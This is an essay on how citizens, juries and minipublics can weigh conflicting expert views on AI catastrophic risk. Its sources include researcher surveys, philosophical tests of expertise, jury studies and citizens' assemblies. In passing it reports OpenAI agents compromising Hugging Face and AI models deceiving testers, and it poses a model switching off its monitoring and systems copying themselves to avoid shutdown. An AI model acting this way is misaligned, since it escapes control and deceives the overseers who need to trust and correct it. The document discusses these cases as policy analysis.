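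More recent interviews also found some agreement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier companies. The interviewees were divided on whether governments should set "red lines" that AI development must not cross, but almost all favoured measures to make it more transparent. Twenty-five people are too few to represent the field, though the sample included people from both sides of the main divide.

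Both optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. This supports the idea that time is valuable, but it doesn't show that a particular halt would provide it.

Experts' views on slowing down are less settled. In O'Donovan's survey, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour (as reported by Tech Brew), though opposing maximum speed doesn't necessarily mean wanting a delay. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The questions differ, so the two surveys can't show how many people changed their minds, though the events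 of 2026 very likely changed some.

Whether a halt could work also depends on questions experts disagree on. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 experts how many actors will be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected a few actors, 54% expected dozens of states and other groups, and hardly anyone chose an answer in between. A halt would be much easier to enforce if there were only a few. Averaging the answers would produce a forecast that almost none of the experts made.

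### Why they see the risk differently

Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a major machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control and, if necessary, switch off. The other saw advanced AI as something like an agent that would develop its own drives, including self-preservation. The table shows average agreement with four of his statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

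| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Many of the experts did not know the main ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. It is the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful for systems with very different goals. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

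Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

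His survey also included a small experiment. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts, among them a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe, and asked about the same beliefs before and after. Opinions changed too little to distinguish from chance, which is a little discouraging for anyone hoping that experts will soon agree. But the experts spent less than five minutes reading, and only 87 of them continued past the text to the last part of the survey.

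### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts. He listed five kinds of evidence she could use: the two experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals of their competence by other experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

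A novice can't judge most technical arguments about AI directly, but Goldman thinks she can sometimes judge them indirectly by watching how each side handles objections. If a sceptic says that we can always switch a dangerous system off, and a critic replies that the system might already have copied itself to other computers, she can at least notice whether the sceptic has an answer. But she may end up trusting the better debater, and people who often appear on television have had a lot of practice at debating.

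A novice can easily count the experts who support a claim, but each additional expert adds evidence only if they don't simply copy the others. Suppose a novice thinks a safety measure has a 50% chance of being good, and an expert is twice as likely to sign a statement supporting it if it's good than if it isn't. One signature raises the chance to 67%. A second signature from an expert who judged independently raises it to 80%, and ten independent signatures make it almost certain that the measure is good. But if the other nine experts sign whatever the first one signs, their signatures add no evidence and the chance stays at 67%. This is Goldman's main worry about relying on numbers, and he gives the example of a guru whose followers believe everything he says.

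The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are only partly independent witnesses. They work for a handful of companies, see the same models and talk to each other. By the earlier formula for correlated voters, a correlation of only 0.1 between their judgments would make them equivalent to about ten independent people. Some signed partly to influence others. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Their agreement is still valuable because they have seen unreleased systems. A voter should take it as one good piece of evidence, and be similarly cautious about agreement among a thousand academics who learned from the same textbooks.

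*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the human surveys, so agreement among 241 of them may be little more informative than agreement among two or three.

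Novices usually learn what other experts think of someone's competence through prizes, degrees and posts. These can help them rule out a crank but not choose between Hinton and LeCun. A prize for making neural networks work is also little evidence of a person's judgment about what AI companies or governments will do. It is also unclear whose appraisal should count. Safety researchers can point out that many machine learning experts don't know the field of AI safety. Those experts can reply that safety researchers know less about how to build the systems, which Field also found, although the difference was slight.

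Interests are easier to discover but harder to interpret. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. National security experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* warned that policymakers who can't separate hype from technical reality may rely too much on the industry. Yet *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that when company executives signed letters warning about AI in 2023, critics accused some of them of trying to shut out competitors. If a reassuring executive is selling a product and a worried one is protecting a monopoly, nothing an executive could say would count as evidence. Safety organisations have interests too, since they would lose much of their funding if the risk turned out to be small.

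It helps to ask what someone stands to lose by making a statement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents compromised Hugging Face. That pause and Jacob Coxon's decision to leave the industry are better evidence of real concern than an essay. But a sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere, and they can still be wrong.

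Goldman considered track records especially promising, because a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, so the novice has to rely on how well people predicted other things. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on short-term questions. But the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Since short-term accuracy was unrelated to people's views on long-term risk, the record gives no reason to prefer either figure.

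Predictions about the steps leading to disaster would be more useful. Someone who said years ago that AI systems would deceive their testers deserves some credit now, and so does anyone who correctly predicted that a particular safeguard would hold. But giving credit fairly also requires counting failed predictions, and few experts publish a full list of theirs.

### Anderson's tests

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that anyone with a basic education and access to the web could do this kind of checking and work out whom to believe about climate change. In her method, citizens first rank people by expertise, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leading researchers in the relevant one. They then judge honesty by looking for conflicts of interest, misleading use of data and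 misrepresentation of opponents. They also judge epistemic responsibility, which experts lack if they avoid peer review, associate with cranks, or keep repeating a claim without answering those who have refuted it. Finally, citizens look for a consensus among the people who are left.

This works well for climate change, because there is an established field and its members overwhelmingly agree. The first step is hard to apply to the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no agreement on which field is relevant. A voter would get different answers depending on whether she ranked machine learning professors, safety researchers or forecasters highest. Avoiding peer review is also little reason to distrust an expert when both worried and optimistic experts publish their most important arguments on blogs, partly because AI moves faster than journals do. The final step fails because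 the experts have not reached a consensus.

The tests of honesty and responsibility still work. A voter can check whether a sceptic keeps saying that AI can't do original mathematics, and whether someone who predicted a disaster by a certain date admits the mistake when the date passes without one. She can also check whether each side describes the other's view in words the other side would accept. She still won't have a probability, but she could rule out some of the experts.

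### What open disagreement does to the public

Most experiments on conflicting experts are about subjects other than AI. Gustafson and Rice reviewed many of them in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) and found that audiences usually reacted badly to disagreement between scientists, while a stated margin of error mostly did no harm and sometimes increased trust. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Aklin and Urpelainen found that telling Americans about even a modest amount of dissent among scientists lowered their support for environmental regulation.

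News reports can make experts look more divided than they are by giving each side equal space, a practice called false balance. Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He showed people exactly how many members of a panel of economists agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less difference between the questions on which the panel nearly agreed and those on which it was split, even though they had the correct numbers.

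Experts disagree about the chance that AI will cause extinction, so a balanced report on that question wouldn't misrepresent them. But a debate between an optimist and a pessimist could make viewers think experts disagree about everything, including transparency and safety research. A journalist could avoid this by asking both guests which measures they support.

People's values also affect whom they count as an expert. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan and colleagues described a fictional scientist with a doctorate and a post at a leading university, and varied only what he believed. If he called climate change a serious risk, people with egalitarian values were far more likely than individualists to consider him a trustworthy expert. If he doubted the risk, the reverse was true. Someone who judges experts this way can sincerely follow "the scientists" while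 listening only to those she agrees with.

The same could happen with AI. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 and found that individualism, egalitarianism, caution about risk in general and scepticism about technology helped to explain people's views of AI. The survey didn't test whether people use these values to decide which AI experts to believe, but they probably do, as they do on other issues.

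Few experiments have tested the effects of warnings about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three, with 10,800 people. Reading headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. So warnings can have some effect, at least briefly. But each person read only one kind of headline, while someone who follows AI news for a month will see both warnings and reassurances from people with equally impressive credentials.

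### Company leaders and a real incident

Company leaders are the most prominent people warning about AI, and most Americans don't trust them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had little. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Yet 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. People can share the leaders' worry without trusting them, perhaps because they think the leaders are part of the danger. In the same poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

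Focus groups in the summer show how this distrust might affect persuasion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to a script about AI risk as they listened. In July, they heard that they should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were warning about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

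In August, Engagious replaced the three men in its script with an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive, and that risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real.

The result is plausible, but the test was weak. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI was making people dumber with the claim that it was dehumanising them. Either change could have helped, and so could news about AI between the two rounds. People in a focus group also influence each other, and nobody knows whether the participants felt the same way a month later. A better test would randomly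 assign a few thousand people to hear the leaders' warning, the incident, both or neither, then question them again after several weeks.

People also have to choose whose account of an incident to believe. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the agents weren't "rogue" and that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. He says journalists who repeated the dramatic version were advertising the power of OpenAI's products. Conservatives who distrusted Altman's warnings in July may not have realised in August that much of the information about the incident comes from OpenAI. Even if Higgins is right, a leading company failed to contain its agents, which is a good reason to want outside checks.

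### When following experts still works

A voter can support a policy without deciding which experts are right about extinction. Participants in Engagious' first round backed all six policies in the script, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if those standards slowed development. If experts who disagree about the danger agree on a measure, she can follow them without choosing between them. She should check that they mean the same thing, though, because "transparency" could mean anything from a yearly report to on-site inspections.

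On a halt, where the experts don't agree, she can ask whose mistake would do more harm. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of disaster at p₁ and an optimist puts it at p₂. She gives the pessimist a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the optimist the rest. If a measure would remove a fraction e of the risk, the disaster would do harm L and the measure itself would cost D, then the measure is worthwhile when

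e × [w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂] × L > D

Suppose a pessimistic expert puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20%, an optimistic one puts it at 0.1%, and a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as the burden of an incident-reporting rule. If the rule would remove 1% of the risk, a voter should support it as long as she gives the pessimist a weight of at least 5%. A year's halt might remove 10% of the risk but be 100 times as burdensome as the rule, so she should support it only if she gives the pessimist about half the weight. A voter with no idea which expert is right could therefore be confident about the reporting rule and undecided about the halt.

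A weakness of this method is that anyone can demand attention by naming a frightening enough number. If she gave 5% of the weight to every stranger who predicted certain doom, she would end up supporting almost any precaution. Anderson's tests of honesty and responsibility help because they let her ignore people who haven't earned any weight.

She also needs an estimate of e, and AI researchers may not be the best people to ask for it. According to Axios, the Trump administration objects that America can't pause because China won't, which is a claim about China rather than neural networks. If a halt let a less careful developer take the lead, e could be negative, and then a pessimist about AI should oppose the halt more strongly than an optimist. Short delays and better intelligence about rivals could settle some of this within a year or two, while researchers might disagree about extinction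 for much longer.

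## Learning from juries that weigh conflicting expert testimony

American jurors often have to choose between experts who contradict each other on subjects the jurors have never studied. In the lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup, each side called scientists to argue about whether it causes the cancer non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and jurors had to make sense of experiments on rodents and statistics on patients. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes how some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for Monsanto, which made Roundup. The judge Learned Hand asked in 1901 how any jury could choose between experts, since courts call them only because jurors lack the knowledge to decide alone.

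A voter choosing between Hinton and LeCun has the same problem as a juror weighing conflicting experts, but there is far more evidence about jurors, because researchers have studied them since the 1950s. Jurors hear both sides at length and have to reach a decision, so if they can't follow expert evidence, there is little hope for voters who see a few headlines. If jurors can follow it, ordinary people can judge experts under good conditions, though voters may never have them.

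### Deciding which experts a jury may hear

Judges screen expert witnesses before jurors hear them. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for ensuring that scientific testimony is reliable and relevant. Many judges had previously asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera lists the main criteria the justices suggested: whether the theory can be proved false, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. The justices expected the judge's instructions, cross-examination and opposing evidence to limit the harm from any bad science that jurors still heard.

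Evidence that a current AI model deceives its testers might well meet these criteria, because other researchers can repeat the test and measure its errors. A forecast that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction probably would not, because it has no known error rate and experts don't agree on it. So a jury might never hear the forecast, even if it were correct.

Judges aren't especially good at this screening. Kovera and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit testimony based on a psychological study, and gave some of them a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges were as likely to admit the flawed versions as the sound one. Lawyers did no better. When Kovera and other colleagues showed them the same materials, 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study made no difference to their decisions.

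### How often juries agree with judges

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in thousands of trials in the 1950s to record the verdict they would have given without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. In the criminal trials, the jury was more lenient than the judge in 19% of cases and harsher in 3%. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of this work with newer criminal trials and found essentially the same rate of agreement. Judges were more likely than juries to convict when the evidence was of medium strength.

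Agreement of 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each convicted 80% of defendants at random would agree 68% of the time. And if every case has a correct verdict, either the judge or the jury was wrong in each of the 22% of cases where they disagreed.

There is some evidence that confusion among jurors wasn't the main cause, however. Hans notes that judges and juries disagreed about as often in simple trials as in complex ones, whereas jurors who couldn't follow difficult evidence should have disagreed with the judge more often when the evidence was difficult. (A judge and jury whom the same expert had misled would still agree.)

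Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, looked more closely at 13 complex trials on subjects such as polluted groundwater and trade secrets in chemistry. He considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible, and blamed the problems in the weaker ones largely on lawyers and judges. In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, so the jury compensated every plaintiff as if they would all become as ill as the worst affected. The jurors reasoned sensibly from one-sided evidence. Citizens who hear about AI from only one company or campaign group could easily make the same kind of mistake.

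### Whether jurors follow the argument or the credentials

In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel tested what jurors do when they can't follow an expert. They showed 54 people a video of an invented trial in which a man blamed his cancer on PCBs, industrial chemicals he had been exposed to at work. His expert had either a distinguished or a modest career, and gave the same evidence either in plain language or in jargon such as "hepatomegaly." The company's expert always had a distinguished career and used jargon.

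| Plaintiff's expert | Voted for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, distinguished career | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest career | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, distinguished career | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest career | 83% | 70% |

The expert's career seems to have mattered when people found him hard to understand. When he spoke plainly, a distinguished career gave him no advantage, and the apparent disadvantage was small enough to be chance. But the experiment was very small. In the jargon groups, 91% and 64% are roughly 11 of 12 people and 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues report that difference as highly significant, but by a standard test it would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The estimates in the last column differ more clearly. Nobody cross-examined the experts, and participants decided without discussing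 the case.

Real jurors describe themselves as more thorough. Ivković and Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials for *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003) and concluded that the jurors judged both the expert and the content of the testimony. But people don't always know what swayed them, so recordings are better evidence than interviews.

In the Arizona Jury Project, Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 real civil juries. Arizona lets jurors question witnesses, and these jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% (about 15 questions) were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. During deliberations, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

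Jurors can discuss the substance of expert testimony and still reach the wrong verdict. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, adapted the PCB case for 32 mock juries of six students each. One expert described a sound experiment on rats, and the other a flawed one with no control group. About 80% of what the students said about the experts concerned the content of their testimony. Yet only 13 juries agreed on the verdict that the sound experiment supported. About six couldn't agree within the half hour allowed, so roughly 13 sided with the flawed experiment, and the juries that reached a verdict were right about as often as chance would predict.

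A lawyer questioned the expert with the flawed experiment about his pay and credentials in front of all the juries. For half of them, the lawyer also pointed out the experiment's flaws. Discussion made individual jurors more accurate if they had heard about the flaws. If they had heard only about pay and credentials, jurors who don't enjoy thinking hard seemed to become less accurate as they talked. Voters can learn something from an AI expert's employer or shareholdings, as the research on endorsements suggests, but to judge a safety test they may need someone to explain its specific flaws.

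### When a second expert makes jurors doubt both

The legal system relies on opposing experts to expose each other's mistakes. In 2008, Lora Levett and Kovera tested this by having members of the public read a trial summary in which the defence expert's research was either good or poor. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert. According to Hans, these people became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good. The opposing expert didn't make them better at spotting poor research.

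Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, traces this scepticism to the assumptions that experts are "hired guns" and that a field whose experts disagree has no consensus. Many people probably make both assumptions about AI, given how little they trust the leaders of AI companies.

Other experiments have had more encouraging results. *Battling to a Draw* (2025), from the American forensic statistics research centre CSAFE, describes a study by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett of fingerprint evidence, which the public tends to think is infallible. A defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge or that it ruled the defendant out. An expert who only explained the method's error rates was less effective.

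Jurors can also use track records, one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, if somebody supplies them. CSAFE reports that after cross-examination, mock jurors were less willing to convict on the testimony of a forensic examiner who had done badly on proficiency tests, but they still convicted most of the time. In an experiment that the National Institute of Justice describes, an examiner's experience impressed jurors more than validation of the method did, although it didn't seem to change their verdicts.

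Hearing both sides doesn't always bring people closer to agreement. Hans describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one showing that it deterred crime and one showing that it didn't. Each group was more convinced by the study it agreed with, and the two groups ended up further apart.

### Mistakes with probabilities

Jurors say that statistics are among the hardest evidence to follow. A common error is the prosecutor's fallacy. If 1% of the population would match the DNA from a crime scene, and the defendant matches, people tend to conclude that he is 99% likely to be guilty. They have mistaken the 1% chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

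The same mistake is easy to make about AI safety tests. Suppose that 1% of AI models are dangerous, and that a test catches every dangerous model but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 100 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones, so a model that fails has about a 50% chance of being dangerous, not the 99% that someone might assume. The opposite error, which lawyers call the defence attorney's fallacy, would be to ignore the result because so many safe models also fail, even though failing raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 50%.

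Jurors can misread verbal descriptions of evidence as badly as numbers. The National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes a study by Kristy Martire of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, meaning that it was 4.5 times as likely if the defendant was guilty as if he was innocent. Mock jurors who saw the number thought him slightly more likely to be guilty than before, which was correct. Those who read that the evidence was "weak or limited," the recommended verbal translation, thought him less likely to be guilty. A company that reports "limited evidence" of deception in a new model may therefore reassure people with a result that should worry them a little.

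### Aids that help jurors

Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2010), in *Science in the Jury Box*, tested ways to help jurors in a mock trial where two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs in a suspect's sweatshirt. They report that jurors understood the biology moderately well, and better after deliberating. Those with less formal education gained the most from the discussion. Jurors who worried about the dangers of science understood the evidence less well, while enthusiasm for science made no difference.

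Some of the juries had notebooks containing the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist that took them through the decision. Both aids improved the jurors' understanding. Taking notes and asking questions have often helped in other studies but made no difference here, perhaps because the trial lasted only an hour.

Better presentation can also make opposing experts more useful. According to the Association for Psychological Science, jurors judged research better when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show its flaws. A well-informed cross-examination helped them notice a missing control group, but not an unreliable psychological test.

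Jurors could also take a short course before the trial. Hans cites a small study in which a video about the patent system greatly increased jurors' knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the video favoured the patent office's point of view. An official introduction to AI risk would meet similar objections that would be harder to answer, because there is less agreement about what it should include.

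Some courts, mainly in Australia and Canada, have experts testify together, a practice often called hot-tubbing. The experts first write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At trial they discuss only the disagreements and question each other in front of the court. American courts have rarely tried hot-tubbing, according to the Civil Jury Project (2016).

The evidence on whether joint expert testimony helps jurors is mixed. A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes an experiment in which jurors watched a one-hour robbery trial with an insanity defence. When the experts testified separately, jurors tended to side with the one who had better credentials, regardless of how strong the evidence was. When the experts testified together, credentials had no effect. But Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*,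 tested joint testimony with 150 people from a jury pool and found that it changed neither their understanding nor their verdicts. Their existing attitudes to the insanity defence mattered more.

Testifying together doesn't make experts less biased. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the waters*, found that experts who initially favoured the prosecution or the defence stayed partisan under either procedure. In the Grantome report, court-appointed experts were less biased than those working for either side. Krauss and colleagues found that using court-appointed experts made no difference to verdicts, but it could still give jurors better evidence. For AI, this supports having evaluators whom the companies don't choose or pay.

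Hans doesn't recommend replacing ordinary jurors with highly educated ones. Education helps people follow scientific evidence, but it may also make them better at interpreting the evidence to suit their own views. In one study of climate change, people who knew more science were more biased in how they judged new information. Hans prefers diverse twelve-person juries that must reach a unanimous verdict, because they tend to discuss the evidence more thoroughly.

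### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed taking scientific disputes that affect public policy to a special court with scientists as judges. Advocates for each side would present evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges would come from neighbouring fields, so they could follow the arguments without having a stake in them. They would publish their findings about the facts and leave the policy to politicians.

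A presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea in 1976, but the government never set up the court. Critics objected that facts and values are hard to separate, because somebody has to choose the questions and decide how much evidence is enough. They also feared that advocates would care more about winning than about the truth, and that people would treat an official verdict as more certain than it was.

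The first objection is stronger for some questions about AI than for others. Whether a model tried to switch off its monitoring during a test is mostly a factual matter, and a panel of scientists would be more likely than a jury to notice a badly designed test. Whether the model is safe enough to release depends partly on how much risk people will accept. Choosing the judges would also be difficult, for the same reasons that it is hard to agree on who counts as an AI expert. A science court might still be useful for a few narrow questions that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

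### What carries over to AI

The results on plain language, checklists and visual demonstrations probably apply to AI, because they concern how people process technical evidence of any kind. So does the finding that discussion helps people with less education. However, jurors work under very different conditions from voters in an election.

| | Jury | Voters deciding on a one-year halt |
|---|---|---|
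| Attendance | Compulsory | People can ignore the subject |
| One person's influence | Can block a unanimous verdict | Almost none |
| Choice of experts | A judge screens them | Anyone can speak |
| Question | Narrow, such as whether a chemical caused one man's cancer | Broad, involving several companies and countries |
| Events | Mostly in the past | Mostly in the future |
| Standard of proof | Set by law | None |

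The first two rows matter most for the argument that slowing AI would give the public time to understand its risks. A trial largely removes the problem of rational ignorance, because jurors have to listen and each one's opinion counts. Most jurors learn what they need within days or weeks. A year's slowdown would give voters much longer, but nobody would require them to spend that time learning about AI.

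Jurors also have the advantage of judging past events. Roundup had been on sale for decades before the trials, so experts could compare people who had used it with people who hadn't. No one can make such a comparison for an AI system that doesn't exist yet, and after an irreversible disaster there would be no trial. A jury could do more with an AI incident that has already happened. It could decide, for example, whether OpenAI had ignored warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its verdict would be some evidence of how carefully a leading company controls its systems.

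In most civil cases, the standard of proof is whether a claim is more likely true than not. After one jury found that Roundup had probably caused a man's cancer, the judge remarked that the scientific question was still open. Applying the civil standard to technical AI risk would be badly misleading. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. Jurors who accepted that figure would have to find that AI will not cause such a disaster, and the public might take the verdict to mean that AI is safe. It would be better to ask jurors whether the chance is above a limit set by elected legislators, such as 1%.

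## Convening a small group of citizens to study a technical question

A minipublic is a group of ordinary people whom organisers pay to spend several days on one question, which gives them some of a juror's advantages. Names for such groups include citizens' assembly, citizens' jury and consensus conference. In a related method, Deliberative Polling, up to several hundred people discuss a subject in small groups and fill in the same private questionnaire before and after. DemocracyNext, which promotes such events, says more than 1,000 have taken place worldwide.

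### Why members have a reason to learn

Suppose a panel of 40 citizens votes on a one-year halt in AI training. If each of the other 39 is equally likely to vote either way, a member has about a 1 in 8 chance of casting the deciding vote. Even if Congress has only a 1% chance of following the panel, her chance of deciding the policy is about 1 in 800, compared with 1 in 60 million for a voter in a presidential election.

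That still isn't enough for Downs's selfish citizen, who would gain about $1.25 from fifty hours of study, so pay and organisation have to supply the rest of the incentive. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions* explains that keeping the group small lets organisers spend more on each member, including pay, childcare, briefings and access to experts. Pay can get a person to attend, but having to explain her opinion to the seven other people at her table probably does more to make her concentrate.

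An experiment in 2006 suggests that people will learn about an issue when they have a chance to discuss it with their representative. The political scientists Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer arranged for members of Congress to discuss immigration with small groups of constituents. The constituents learned more about the subject than a control group, mostly by paying more attention to it outside the session. How much they learned didn't depend on how much they had known about politics before.

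### From the question to the vote

Organisers first decide how broad the question should be. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a November 2025 assembly in which the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, asked 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland about AI in general. They made 20 proposals, ranging from a federal AI office to more money for sports clubs. A month earlier, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covered only the contents of one Colorado law.

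A broad question lets members raise problems that the organisers overlooked, but if it's too broad, the recommendations will be so general that nobody could object to them. A narrow question is more likely to produce an answer that legislators can use, though members will keep asking about things the organisers ruled out if it's too narrow. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept, which doesn't require them to diagnose a technical incident. So it would be better to ask members when, if ever, the government should delay training than to ask them for the probability of extinction.

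*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual way to find members, in which organisers invite a random sample and then hold a lottery among those who accept. The EPFL AI Center sent 7,000 letters and got 734 replies, and only 177 people, or 2.5% of those invited, were willing and able to attend. Even a random draw therefore involves a lot of self-selection.

A simple lottery among the Swiss volunteers would have produced a group with too many graduates, although it is easy to explain and hard to rig. About 49% of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 44% of everyone who replied. The organisers therefore gave volunteers different chances of selection, and 37.5% of the final group were graduates. They were less successful at balancing political views, as people well to the right made up 11% of those who replied and 8% of the panel. For a panel on slowing AI, it would make sense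 to balance people's existing level of worry too. Comparing the members' first questionnaire with a survey of the general public would show whether the balancing had worked.

The size of the group involves another trade-off. Forty people can write a report together, but if 60% of them support a halt, the margin of error on that figure is about 15 percentage points. With 320 people it is about five, but a group that large can't easily agree on a text.

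Somebody then has to choose the witnesses. An advisory committee with members from opposing camps can find good ones quickly, but may overlook people outside its own circles. In the consensus conferences that the Danish Board of Technology began in 1987, a panel of about 15 lay people wrote the questions and helped to choose the experts. Lay people have more control this way, but they have to choose before they know much. When experts disagree, the organisers have to decide how many to invite from each side. Equal numbers are reasonable on the probability of an AI catastrophe, but would create a false balance on a safety test that nearly all specialists accept. It is a warning sign if one witness answers most of the questions.

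Before the hearings, the opposing experts can write a joint statement, as they do in hot-tubbing, and add a list of what nobody knows. If the question is whether to halt AI development, they might agree that AI models have deceived their testers, dispute whether current safeguards would hold for more capable models, and admit that they can't predict how China would respond. Joint statements take a long time to write and can become bland. Separate briefings are quicker and livelier, but members have to work out where the experts differ. The preparation has failed if the panel's final report treats a disputed claim as settled.

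Facilitators keep the discussion going and stop a few people from dominating it. Good ones also notice when someone is lost. Moderating with software is cheaper and treats every group alike, so organisers could run hundreds of groups at once. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can match some of the effects of face-to-face Deliberative Polls. In a forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran for Meta, an AI-assisted platform managed the speaking queue and encouraged quiet people to speak. Over 90% of participants said it gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% said it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

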